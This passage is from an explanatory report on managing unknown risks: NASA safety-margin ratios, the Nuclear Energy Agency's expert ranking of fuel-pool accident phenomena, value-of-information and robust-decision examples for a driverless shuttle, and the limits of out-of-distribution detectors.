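The resulting guidelines link the margin ratio to a project's technology, schedule and management. In the table below, a design is "novel" if it uses significantly new technology, combines existing technology in a new way, scales it beyond what engineers know, or has parts so tightly coupled that a problem in one spreads quickly to others. The last column applies each ratio to a total limit of 1 in 100.

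| Margin ratio | Conditions | Record behind it | Highest known risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta, Soyuz and Molniya after 125 flights | 1 in 100 |
| About 1 | New system without a novel design; mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management | Delta, first 75 flights | 1 in 200 |
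| About 2 | Novel design; moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management | Atlas, first 75 flights | 1 in 300 |
| About 2 | Novel design; significant time pressure; but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, if the improvements made after Columbia had already been in place | 1 in 300 |
| About 4 | Novel design; significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, with some support from reactors and studies of human error | 1 in 500 |
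| Up to 9 | Design well beyond existing knowledge; extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical management | Soyuz and Molniya, first 75 flights | 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose NASA will accept a 1 in 100 risk of losing the crew of a new capsule. The design is novel, the schedule is tight, and a hierarchical management gives cost as much weight as safety, so the margin ratio is 4. The known risk must then stay below:

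0.01 / (1 + 4) = 0.002, or 1 in 500

If analysts calculate a known risk of 1 in 300, the capsule fails the test because its estimated total risk is five times that, or 1 in 60. Engineers could add backup equipment until the known risk falls to 1 in 500. Alternatively, managers could put safety ahead of cost and make it easier for staff to raise problems. This would lower the ratio of total to known risk from 5 to about 2, and the capsule would just pass without any change to its hardware.

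The table therefore gives managers a reason to run projects better, but also to describe their organisation as more open than it is. Passing also does not guarantee that the total risk is within the limit, and a capsule that only just passes could easily be over it. This is because NASA treats this margin as a best estimate of the missing risk, whereas a mass margin should be large enough to give high confidence.

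### Weaknesses in the evidence

These records all suggest that a new, complex system is usually more dangerous than its risk calculation shows. They give much weaker support for choosing a ratio of 4 over a ratio of 2.

The "actual" risk of the early Shuttle flights comes from a model. If each flight had a 1 in 12 chance of killing the crew, the chance of completing the first 24 safely was only about 12%. NASA may have been lucky, but the model may also be too pessimistic, which would make the ratio too high. The 1 in 42 figure is uncertain too, because nobody knows what a thorough analysis in 1981 would have found. Analysts who took the O-rings more seriously would have estimated a risk closer to 1 in 12.

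The nuclear figure is based on only three accidents. At the rate the Reactor Safety Study predicted, there would be about 0.75 core melt accidents in 15,080 years of reactor operation. Three accidents are statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.8 to 12 times the prediction. The study also covered American reactors, while two of the accidents happened elsewhere, one of them in a Soviet-designed reactor. The count treats Fukushima as one accident, although three reactors melted down there. Counting each reactor separately would raise the ratio of actual to predicted accidents from 4 to nearly 7.

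People also disagree about how to classify Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues count it as a known risk, which leaves one core melt from known causes in about 15,000 years. This is close to the predicted rate, which supports their view that the original calculation was about right for the hazards it covered. They accept that some would call Fukushima an underappreciated risk, but reply that a single accident could also be a rare event that happened by chance. The overall ratio of 4 is the same either way, but the argument that unknown and underappreciated risks explain the gap depends partly on the classification.

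A separate problem with the launcher evidence is that most of these programmes never had a probabilistic risk assessment, so the study had to infer the known risk from the failure record. Other researchers who used different methods on the same data got significantly higher or lower early failure rates. The table also doesn't quite match the analysis behind it. For Delta, the study found that the total risk at the start was about equal to the known risk, which implies a margin ratio of 0, yet the table uses Delta to justify a ratio of about 1.

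Most rows of the table are based mainly on one launcher family, and one describes a Shuttle programme that never existed. There are too few cases to separate the effect of time pressure from that of new technology or hierarchical management. The people who judged these conditions already knew how each programme had turned out. Benjamin and colleagues present the ratios as an indication of typical sizes and advise using other data where appropriate.

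Both Shuttle accidents came from underappreciated risks, so they are poor evidence about hazards that nobody has thought of. Benjamin and colleagues argue that mature technology and extensive testing had removed most of the unknown hazards before the first flight. A programme with less testing could have many more. Engineers can also test an underappreciated hazard directly, so a margin is not the only remedy. After the Columbia accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a large hole in it, a test that NASA could have run before the accident.

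### Current NASA guidance

In 2014, NASA's safety thresholds did not specify how to account for risks missing from the analysis. *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) tells managers to include these risks. In one example, the risk of losing the crew is 1 in 100 in simulations of a complex mission with new technology. The missing risk could be as much as four times the known risk, so managers should compare a total of about 5 in 100 with the level they will tolerate.

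The handbook recommends estimating the margin using *leading indicators*, measurable conditions that have tended to precede trouble, such as complexity, novelty and schedule pressure. For example, robotic missions at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that failed or fell short tended to have too little funding for their complexity. An analyst could use this record to estimate the extra risk of a new mission with a small budget and a complicated design, without knowing exactly what would go wrong.

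The handbook applies the same method to cost. If the estimate based on identified risks is $2 billion but the estimate based on comparable projects is $3 billion, the margin is $1 billion. Analysts put more effort into more important projects. For the most important class, they consider every indicator they can identify. For the least important, they consider only safety and major damage to more valuable systems connected to the project.

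The handbook does not prescribe a fixed ratio, and one of its examples shows how much this leaves to judgement. Dezfuli and colleagues describe a project that uses new technology under significant time pressure, but puts safety ahead of cost and has inclusive management. They assume a margin ratio of 4, while the original table gives about 2 for the same conditions. If the known risk is 1 in 100, the estimated total risk is 3 in 100 with a ratio of 2 and 5 in 100 with a ratio of 4.

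## Ranking gaps and deciding which to close

A safety margin allows for risk that the analysis missed but does not reduce it. To reduce that risk, engineers have to study the gaps in their knowledge or change the system so that the gaps matter less. They usually don't have the time or money to address every gap. The nuclear industry often chooses among them by asking experts how important each gap is and how much people already know about it. Decision analysts ask whether filling a gap would change what anyone does.

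### Polling experts about fuel pools

Spent nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after it leaves the reactor, so plants store it in racks at the bottom of a deep pool of water. The water can slowly boil away if the cooling system fails, or drain out if the pool cracks. Uncovered fuel can overheat, burst its metal tubes (cladding) and release radioactive material. The fuel in Fukushima's pools stayed safe in 2011, but the accident led regulators to review what they knew about such pools. Most of that knowledge came from experiments and computer models designed for reactor cores.

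The review recommended a *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table*, or PIRT. The NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* describes this as a systematic way of gathering information from experts and ranking its importance. The NRC and its contractors developed the method in the late 1980s to decide which physical processes, or phenomena, a computer model of a reactor had to represent well. Panels originally ranked only importance but later ranked current knowledge too, which turns the table into a list of research needs. *Study of a methodology of identifying important research problems* (2014) adapted the method in this way to find research topics for crack inspection, and researchers have since asked experts to rank topics in AI safety.

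The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table* (2018) contains the results for fuel pools. The agency brings together governments that use nuclear power, and its panel represented 23 organisations from 15 countries, including regulators, research institutes and companies. The panel first defined a typical pool (12 metres long, 8 wide and 11 deep) and two accidents. In the first, a crack drains the pool within hours, and in the second, the cooling fails and the water boils off slowly. The panel divided each accident into the periods before the fuel is uncovered, while it is being uncovered, and after the cladding fails.

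Members then proposed every phenomenon they thought relevant, without screening the suggestions. The final list had 130 entries: 31 for the first phase, 38 for the second and 61 for the third. The panel also agreed that, to be important, a phenomenon had to affect the release of radioactive material or hydrogen, the damage to the fuel, the speed of the accident, or the density of the water, which helps to prevent a nuclear chain reaction in the pool.

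Each organisation had one vote on importance and two on knowledge, one for experimental data and one for computer models:

| Weight | Importance | Data | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High: dominant effect | Adequate for pool accidents | Validated for pool accidents |
| 0.5 | Medium: moderate effect | Some, but too little or from other conditions | Approximate |
| 0 | Low: little or no effect | None | None validated |

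The members had about a month to consult colleagues, and they were told to vote only on what they knew well. The importance level I is the average weight of the votes:

I = (N_high + 0.5 × N_medium) / (N_high + N_medium + N_low)

The knowledge levels for data and models, K_d and K_m, are averages of the same kind. A phenomenon deserves attention if it is important and poorly known, so the agency multiplied importance by the two shortfalls in knowledge. It then divided the product by the largest one in the same phase to get the *relevance*:

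R = I(1 − K_d)(1 − K_m) / largest product in the phase

A second score, the *dispersion*, shows how far the experts disagreed. It multiplies the standard deviations of the three sets of votes and again divides by the largest product in the phase:

D = σ(I) σ(K_d) σ(K_m) / largest product in the phase

After a first vote, the panel met to discuss the phenomena with high scores on either measure. It clarified some definitions, regrouped some entries and voted again.

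### One phenomenon from vote to priority

Water in a fuel pool warms as it rises past the fuel, and cooler water flows in from below. In most modern racks, each fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) stands in its own closed cell, so some cells can get much less water than others. Water in a cell with hot fuel and a weak flow may start to boil while the rest of the pool is still below boiling point. In some racks, the steam could reduce the margin that prevents a chain reaction.

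For the slow accident, 10 organisations rated this uneven flow as highly important, 7 as moderately important and 2 as unimportant:

I = (10 + 0.5 × 7) / 19 = 0.71

Nobody considered the data adequate. Nine voted "some" and eight "none", which gives a knowledge level of 0.26. For models, three voted "adequate", eleven "some" and three "none", which gives 0.50. The product is:

0.71 × (1 − 0.26) × (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.26

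Uneven flow had the largest product of any phenomenon in the first phase, so it got a relevance of 1. Evaporation from the pool's surface was slightly more important, at 0.74, but the panel considered it well understood, so its relevance was only 0.13.

The panel made uneven flow a research priority. It noted that models of the pool usually treat the racks as one porous block, so they cannot show how much water each cell gets. Researchers would need to model the cells in more detail and check the results against experiments.

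The panel considered both the importance of each process and how well it was understood. Large-scale convection in the pool scored 0.53 for importance and the spray of radioactive droplets from bursting bubbles scored 0.51, but only the spray became a priority, because the panel judged that convection was understood well enough. Unstable flow at low water levels also became a priority, although it scored just 0.38. There was hardly any data on it, and the panel reasoned that experts can't accurately judge the importance of a poorly understood process.

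The scores also cannot be compared across phases. Uneven flow, with a product of 0.26, would have had a relevance of only 0.63 in the fuel damage phase, where the largest product was 0.41.

### What the priorities leave out

The panel chose 18 priorities, about half of them concerning the flow of heat, water and air. If a pool has drained, air rising through the racks may cool the fuel, but water that operators inject or spray as an emergency measure could block that air. The panel gave this problem the highest relevance in the fuel damage phase.

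Several other priorities concern chemical reactions between hot cladding and a mixture of steam and air. Laboratories can study these in fairly simple tests, but many of the questions about heat and flow need large, expensive rigs. The votes did not reflect this cost, although the panel discussed it in its recommendations.

The experts also voted as if the accident were already happening, so their votes did not account for its probability. Earlier American studies estimated that an earthquake would rupture a pool 0.2 to 6 times per million years of reactor operation. A top priority for fuel pools could therefore matter less than a minor gap in the analysis of a more common accident.

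The Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledges that its tables cover only phenomena about which something is known, but drawing up such a list can still raise new questions. Heat damage to the pool's concrete and lining, for example, was a fairly new issue that came up during the exercise. A panel can also compare its list with someone else's. The crack inspection study compared its list with a European list of factors that affect inspections, and the two mostly matched, apart from factors such as the inspectors' skill that the study had deliberately excluded.

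### The research that followed

Some of the research on the panel's priorities had started before the vote. The DENOPI project, run by the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, began in December 2013 to collect data on fuel pool accidents and produced a small-scale model pool called MIDI. IRSN also chaired the panel, and many members knew of or worked on such projects. They may have voted for their own research because they had good reason to think it important, or their involvement may have made it seem important to them. We can't tell which from the votes.

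According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *POLCA, The Pool during Loss of Cooling Accident*, a follow-up project is running from April 2024 to March 2028 with a budget of €2.8 million and support from 11 organisations. It uses the MIDI rig, which has 189 heating elements in place of fuel assemblies, and a second rig with a single full bundle of heated rods. The agency says the project addresses some of the gaps from the ranking but does not specify which. MIDI is suited to studying flow before the fuel is uncovered, such as the uneven flow between cells.

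Early results, which the panel did not have in 2017, give a reason to repeat the vote. *MIDI, a Facility Dedicated to Study the Thermal Hydraulic Characteristics* reports that water turned to steam in three competing ways: by evaporating at the surface, by boiling on the fuel assemblies, and by "flashing", when overheated water rises to where the pressure is lower and suddenly boils. The panel had given overheating of rising water an importance of only 0.37 and had not made it a separate priority. The experiment does not show how much flashing would matter in a full-size pool.

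### How far the experts agreed

The same average can come from agreement or from division. On the interaction between zones of water at different temperatures, 12 of 16 organisations said that approximate models existed, and the other four split evenly between validated models and none, for an average of 0.5. On leaks from heat-damaged concrete, five said that validated models existed, five said that approximate ones did and five said that there were none, which also averages 0.5.

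Depending on the phase, 13–21% of the phenomena had a dispersion above two-thirds, and another 50–58% had one between one-third and two-thirds. The agency thought differences in pool design could explain the most divided votes, especially on the risk of a chain reaction, which does not arise with the natural uranium fuel used in Canada. But apart from the Canadians, nearly all the voters had worked on similar pools, so the agency suspected some of them did not know the phenomena or the existing data well.

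There was more agreement about the priorities. They fill 20 rows of the final table because two of them occur in two phases. Only two of those rows had a dispersion above two-thirds. The agency says this agreement lends confidence to the results. However, the panel had considered dispersion when choosing the priorities, so part of the agreement comes from the selection.

Dispersion is also an imperfect measure. Because it is a product, it is zero whenever all voters agree on importance, no matter how much they disagree about data and models. This happened for several kinds of bubble formation, which every voter considered unimportant when the pool drains quickly.

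Even when the members of one panel agree, another panel might choose different priorities. The agency did not convene a second panel to check. In medicine, Paul Shekelle and colleagues reported in 1998 that three panels given the same task agreed only moderately on when heart operations and hysterectomies were inappropriate.

Small panels are especially sensitive to who takes part. *A phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT) exercise for nuclear power plant* (Nowlen, Olivier and colleagues, 2008) describes a panel of seven on fire models. If one of seven voters switches from low to high importance, the average moves by 0.14, compared with 0.05 among the 19 who voted on uneven flow.

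Engineers can also vary the inputs of a computer model and see which ones change the result. Yurko and Buongiorno (2011), in *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis*, argue for ranking processes this way when the aim is to find out how uncertain a model's results are. This method avoids differences of opinion, but it can't rank a process that the programmers left out of the model.

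### Ranking assumptions

The fuel pool panel never voted on its starting assumptions. It assumed that the fuel and racks were undamaged when the accident began, that no water had sloshed out, and that no debris had fallen in and blocked the tops of the racks, even though explosions at Fukushima had dropped debris into fuel pools.

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, has proposed ranking assumptions directly. Analysts judge how likely reality is to deviate from each assumption, how much the deviation would change the risk, and how strong the knowledge behind these judgements is. Aven and Roger Flage published criteria for this *strength of knowledge* in 2009. It is high only if the simplifications are reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts agree, and people understand the processes involved. It is low if any of these conditions clearly fails.

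The assumption about debris would rank high because it has already proved false once and debris could block the flow of cooling water. The assumption about sloshing would probably rank lower, because losing water from the top of the pool would make it boil sooner but would not block the flow past the fuel.

Judging strength of knowledge separately helps when two probabilities are similar. One analyst may put the chance of a deviation at 1% after checking a thousand records, and another may give the same figure on a hunch. An ordinary risk calculation treats both estimates the same, whereas Aven's scheme marks the hunch as the one to investigate. The grades are coarse, though, and people may grade their own assumptions too generously.

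### Grading where a number came from

NUSAP, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced in a 1990 book, does something similar for individual numbers. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The fuel pool panel needed a figure for how fast a cracked pool would leak and took one from an NRC study. In NUSAP form it might look like this:

| Part | Leak rate |
|---|---|
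| Numeral | 0.1 |
| Unit | Cubic metres per second |
| Spread | Considerable, but not stated as a range |
| Assessment | Good enough to define a severe accident, not to predict one |
| Pedigree | Calculated for one type of American pool in an extreme earthquake; the panel knew of no other such estimate |

The *pedigree* records how people arrived at the number. Analysts usually score it from 0 to 4 on several criteria. On a common scale for empirical basis, a large set of direct measurements scores 4, a modelled value 2 and crude speculation 0. The leak rate would score 2 for empirical basis but close to 0 for validation, because nobody has compared it with a real leak from a cracked pool.

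Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues plotted the pedigree score of each number in a model against its influence on the result. The numbers to improve first have both a weak pedigree and a strong influence. A number's influence depends on which result is being estimated. The leak rate, for example, strongly affects how long operators have to respond, but has very little effect on what happens once the pool is empty.

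### What an answer is worth

These rankings show where knowledge is weak and where it affects the analysis, but not whether better knowledge would change a decision. *Value of information*, which Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard developed in the 1960s, measures that. It is the expected result of deciding after learning the answer, minus the expected result of deciding now.

Suppose the company that runs the driverless shuttle suspects a hidden defect in the braking software and puts its probability at 0.1. It can run a full service, run a limited one at walking pace, or keep the shuttle in the garage. The payoffs below are on a single invented scale that covers both money and injuries:

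| | No defect (0.9) | Defect (0.1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 10 | −200 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 |
| Limited use | 4 | −10 | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 |
| No use | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the company had no limited service to fall back on, it would leave the shuttle in the garage and get 0. With perfect knowledge, it would run the full service whenever there was no defect and stop whenever there was one:

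0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Perfect knowledge would therefore be worth 9. With limited service available, the company already expects 2.6, so the same knowledge is worth only 9 − 2.6 = 6.4. Safe degradation makes closing the gap less valuable because the company has a reasonable option even if it never learns the answer.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose one detects 80% of defects but also raises a false alarm for 10% of sound shuttles. Out of 1,000 companies in this position, 100 would have a defective shuttle and 900 a sound one:

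| | Defective | Sound | Best choice | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | No use | 0 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | Full use | 810 × 10 − 20 × 200 = 4,100 |

After an alarm, the chance of a defect is 47%, and even limited use would lose money on average. The test raises the average payoff per company from 2.6 to 4.1, a gain of 1.5, so the company should buy it at a price of 1 but not at 2.

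This test is much less valuable than perfect knowledge mainly because it misses defects. Raising its detection rate from 80% to 99% would increase its value to 5.3, while removing every false alarm without improving detection would increase it only to 2.4.

The test also leads to more harm. Without it, all 1,000 companies run the limited service, and the 100 with a defect lose 10 each, or 1,000 in total. With it, 20 companies with a defect run the full service and lose 200 each, or 4,000. The test still has the higher total value because the companies with sound shuttles gain more than this. If the companies get the gains and pedestrians suffer the losses, a regulator has good reason not to add them together.

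Valuing gaps one at a time can also be misleading. Suppose there is no limited service and the shuttle might have two independent defects, each with a probability of 0.1 and able to cause the loss of 200. Ruling out one wouldn't change the decision, because the risk of the other is still enough to keep the shuttle in the garage. Studying either alone is therefore worth 0, but studying both is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A panel that votes on each phenomenon separately could miss such a pair.

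### When the probability is a guess

The probability of 0.1 might come from an engineer's hunch. Repeating the calculation with other values shows how much depends on it:

| Probability of a defect | Best choice without more information | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Full use | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 5% | Limited use | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Limited use | 6.4 | 1.5 |
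| 20% | Limited use | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| 40% | No use | 6.0 | 1.4 |

Limited use is best at any probability from about 3% to 29%, so the company could be badly wrong about the probability and still make the right choice. Throughout that range, perfect knowledge is worth between 6.1 and 7.1. The value of the test is less stable, and more than doubles if the probability is 5% rather than 10%.

The size of the loss may also be a guess. If a defect in full use cost 2,000 instead of 200, perfect knowledge would still be worth 6.4, because the company would never knowingly run a full service with a defect. But the test would be worth only 0.4, because the chance of a missed defect would be high enough that the company would have to continue the limited service even after a clear result. This would be true for any loss above about 253, which is not far above the original guess.

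The calculation also covers only the suspected defect. If unidentified defects are twice as likely as the suspected one and just as harmful, the total probability is about 30%, and no use becomes slightly better than limited use. The calculation also leaves out the value of a test revealing something nobody was looking for, so it can underrate exploratory research.

### Looking for what would change the choice

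*Robust decision making* addresses the problem of guessed probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in 2003 at RAND, where Dewar and colleagues had developed assumption-based planning. Analysts start with a proposed plan and test it on a computer against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, rather than agreeing on the most likely future and finding the best plan for it. They look for the conditions in which the plan does badly, then try to find one that does acceptably well across the whole range of futures. They often compare plans by *regret*, the difference between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future.

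Suppose the shuttle's engineers can agree only that the probability of a defect is between 1% and 30%. Full use would fall short of the best choice by at most 53, when the probability is 30%. No use would fall short by at most 7.9 and limited use by at most about 4, both when the probability is 1%. Limited use is therefore the most robust choice, and the engineers can reach that conclusion without deciding which probability in the range is most likely.

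The same approach ranks gaps by how far a number can move before the choice changes. With the other numbers held at their original values, the results for the shuttle are:

| Uncertain quantity | Original value | Limited use stops being best if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a defect | 0.1 | Below 0.03 or above 0.29 |
| Gain from full use | 10 | Above 25 |
| Loss from a defect in full use | 200 | Below 64 |
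| Gain from limited use | 4 | Below 1.1 |
| Loss from a defect in limited use | 10 | Above 36 |

The company should worry more about how bad an accident at walking pace could be than about the loss in full use. If the shuttle could still crush somebody against a wall, the loss might exceed 36, and the limited service would no longer be worth running. An expert panel might well give top priority to the loss in full use because it is the largest number, but today's choice is the same whether that loss is 200 or 2,000.

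RAND analysts used the method with a Southern California water agency that faced many uncertainties, including future rainfall and demand. They found that the agency's long-term plan did badly mainly when three conditions coincided: a much drier climate, a loss of imported water due to climate change, and less rain soaking into the ground. The agency could then concentrate on those three.

Robust decision making still requires guesswork, because somebody has to choose the range of probabilities. If the shuttle's engineers allowed any probability from 0 to 100%, limited use and no use would each have a maximum regret of 10, and the method would no longer favour either. Ruling out probabilities above 30% is still a judgement about probability, though a less demanding one.

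### A rule for closing, limiting or stopping

The choice of how to run a system comes first, because the system may be running while the research goes on. An organisation can begin by asking what it would do if it never learned anything more:

- Allow full use only if it remains the best choice across the whole range of values that informed people consider credible, and if the people exposed to the worst credible loss could reasonably be expected to accept it.
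- Otherwise limit use, provided that the limited form passes the same test.
- If neither form passes, stop.

The organisation should then close a gap if a plausible answer would change this choice and the expected improvement outweighs the burden of the study, including any delay. Gaps that matter only in combination have to be considered together. If no plausible answer would change the choice, the organisation can leave the gap open, keep a margin to cover it, and record what would make it matter.

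The rule leads to a limited shuttle service now and a search for a better test, because the existing test would clear some defective shuttles for full use. The sheet-metal factory should run the dummy-hand test on polished sheets, since it costs little and could change the decision. Until the tests are finished, the factory can press only dull steel, and it should turn down the order if the customer insists on polished sheets.

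## Detecting that a system has left known conditions

Even if the company runs its driverless shuttle as a limited service, the shuttle needs a trigger that makes it slow down or stop in conditions nobody planned for. The trigger can be a limit on a measured quantity, a check on the shuttle's own behaviour, or a statistical test of whether the scene ahead resembles the training data. None of these requires anyone to name the hazard in advance, but each misses some surprises.

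### Limits on measured conditions

*Operating limits* are the conditions in which engineers have shown that a system is safe and allow it to run. For the shuttle, they might be daylight, mapped streets, no ice and at least 100 m of visibility. A *monitor* is a procedure or part of a system that signals when conditions or behaviour differ from what the engineers assumed. The shuttle's monitor compares each measurement with its limit.

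A limit can protect against a hazard that nobody understands, because it only has to mark where experience ends. But it is a poor trigger if people can be talked out of applying it on the day. On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying with seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. They could not prove that a colder seal would fail. NASA officials objected, the company's managers withdrew the advice, and the launch went ahead.

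Limits also fail when the measurement is wrong, as with the stuck gauge at Buncefield. A limit covers only what somebody chose to measure, so the man with the large painting could cross a mapped street on a clear day without breaching any limit. Light rain, low sun and wet leaves may also each be within their limits even though nobody has tested the shuttle in all three at once.

### Checks on the system's own behaviour

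A monitor can also compare what a system does with what it should be doing. If the shuttle brakes and slows at only half the expected rate, something is wrong, whether the cause is worn pads, wet leaves or spilled oil. Engineers can compare the camera's readings with the radar's, or stop the shuttle if its control software misses a regular signal. These checks need to measure results rather than commands, unlike the valve light at Three Mile Island, which misled the operators because it showed only the command.

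*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on a program that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. Corrupted sensor readings were easy to detect. When the craft began to respond differently to its controls, the best detector involved a trade-off with delay, and delay matters for a vehicle that may have only a second or two to react.

Behaviour checks are weakest against confident mistakes. If the shuttle's software misclassifies the painting as a poster on a distant wall, the shuttle will drive smoothly towards it, and the brakes and signals will pass their checks.

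### When a classifier should abstain

The software that recognises objects is a *classifier*, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It can also abstain and leave the decision to a person or a more cautious procedure. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow, who worked on machines for reading printed characters, published the standard rule for when to abstain.

Let p be the probability that the best available label is correct, E the cost of a wrong label and d the cost of abstaining. Answering costs (1 − p)E on average, so the classifier should abstain when this is more than d, which means when:

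p < 1 − d/E

Suppose the shuttle's software labels an object on the road as a plastic bag. If driving into a person is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the shuttle should drive on only if the label is at least 99.9% likely to be correct.

The rule is sound if p is the true probability, but the software has only an estimate learned from its training data. Classifiers usually divide 100% of their confidence among the categories they were trained on, so an object from outside those categories still gets a label, sometimes with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. Low confidence doesn't reliably indicate an unfamiliar object either,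 because a blurred photograph of an ordinary cat can also produce it.

Another method ignores the label and measures how far an input lies from the training examples in the classifier's internal features. But a classifier learns only the features that help separate its training classes. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required telling dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily. The distance measure ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random image of a training class only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models, more data and combinations of models did not remove the underlying problem.

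### Searching for confident errors with human help

Researchers were looking for such errors well before today's language models. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) explains why ordinary checking finds so few. If 1 web page in 1,000 contains hate speech and a filter is right about 95% of pages of either kind, someone would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the filter had passed.

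Instead, they paid members of the public up to 50 cents for each page they found that the filter misclassified, with the highest payments for the errors it made most confidently. In an early version, participants mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged, because these were easier to find, so the researchers made the two kinds of error separate tasks. In the final version, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error in the hate speech filter, compared with 9% in a standard check that sampled pages across all confidence levels. For an adult content filter, the figures were over 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors participants found were offensive pages that the software had classed as harmless with 100% confidence.

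Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, partly automated the search for confident mistakes. They trained a classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it learned to rely on colour and confidently labelled white dogs as cats. Their algorithm grouped the images labelled "cat" by appearance and confidence, obtained the true labels of a few from each group, and sampled more often from groups where it had found errors. With the same number of labels, it did better than checking images at random, those with the least confident labels, or those least like the training data.

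The method depends on errors clustering together and on having features that distinguish the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that without such features, no algorithm would do better than a blind search. They also use "unknown unknown" for any confident error by a model, even one that people know about. In this experiment, they had removed the white dogs from the training data themselves, so they already knew about the hazard.

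Both methods are useful before release or in later reviews. They can't trigger a stop on the road, because a person has to supply the right answer.

### How well detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs

An automatic detector scores each input for how unfamiliar it looks and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that 5% of familiar inputs cause false alarms, then count how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses.

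When unfamiliar images look very different from familiar ones, the best detection results are almost perfect. In *Vision Also You Need* (2026), a detector trained without examples of unfamiliar images missed an average of 4.33% of them in tests where the familiar images were of birds, cars, food or pets.

Similar-looking images are much harder. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, started from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. They found 655 images that belonged to none of the categories but had got in through labelling mistakes, such as a small striped fish labelled as an electric ray. They then tried 21 detectors with a strong image classifier, and the best detector for each set of images gave these results:

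| Unfamiliar images | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set that its makers had checked for familiar images | 16.9% |
| The hardest earlier set | 48.2% |
| The 655 images from ImageNet | 65.0% |

The best system of any kind still missed about 51% of the 655 images. It compared each image with the names of the 1,000 categories and a long list of other names, many suggested by a language model. When the researchers gave it the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it missed only 6%. It could therefore distinguish most of the images once somebody had told it what to look for, but nobody can do that for an unknown unknown. The images had already fooled human labellers, so the test is harder than a random sample of surprises would be.

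Detectors can be trained on examples of unfamiliar images, but Lee and Kang (2026) found in *Dataset identity, not novelty* that much of the apparent benefit comes from recognising the collection the examples came from. They measured how often a detector ranked a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. In tests with CIFAR-100, a standard image collection, one detector scored 94.5% on new images from a collection it had trained on, but 74.7% on a collection it had never seen. A simple formula that used no examples of unfamiliar images scored 80.8%, so the extra training had made the detector worse at spotting unfamiliar images from a new collection. With ImageNet, the drop between seen and unseen collections was smaller, from 98.9% to 91.7%.

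A shuttle company should therefore distrust a detector that its supplier tested only on familiar kinds of surprise. Specialised settings also need their own tests. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which uses industrial images, reports that detectors built on general models of images and text fail on specialised material outside their training data. Methods for predicting how much accuracy a model will lose in new conditions have a similar limit. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they work for some shifts, such as artificial image corruption, but not for all complex real-world changes.

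### Why detection needs assumptions

Better engineering can improve these figures, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. Detection is learnable only when the familiar and unfamiliar data meet certain conditions. If the two overlap, some errors are unavoidable because the same input could come from either. Detection can be unlearnable even if they never overlap.

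Almost every new input differs from the training examples in some way. Each new street scene has a slightly different arrangement of people, shadows and parked cars around the shuttle. A detector that flagged every difference would raise alarms constantly, so it has to treat some differences as ordinary. The training examples alone are not enough to determine which ones, because they include no unfamiliar scenes for comparison.

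Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that a detector can learn to flag unfamiliar inputs if each one is at least some known distance from every familiar input. The detector can then accept anything close to a training example and flag the rest. With enough examples it will cover nearly all familiar inputs, but nobody can say in advance how many are enough unless the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size.

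This fits the test results, in which plants were easy to detect and near relatives of known categories were not. It also means that anyone who claims to detect "anything unusual" is tacitly assuming that unusual inputs are far from known ones. For the shuttle, engineers would have to argue that dangerous scenes look different from safe ones, but a child's foot behind a parked car changes only a few pixels.

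### Language models that decline to answer

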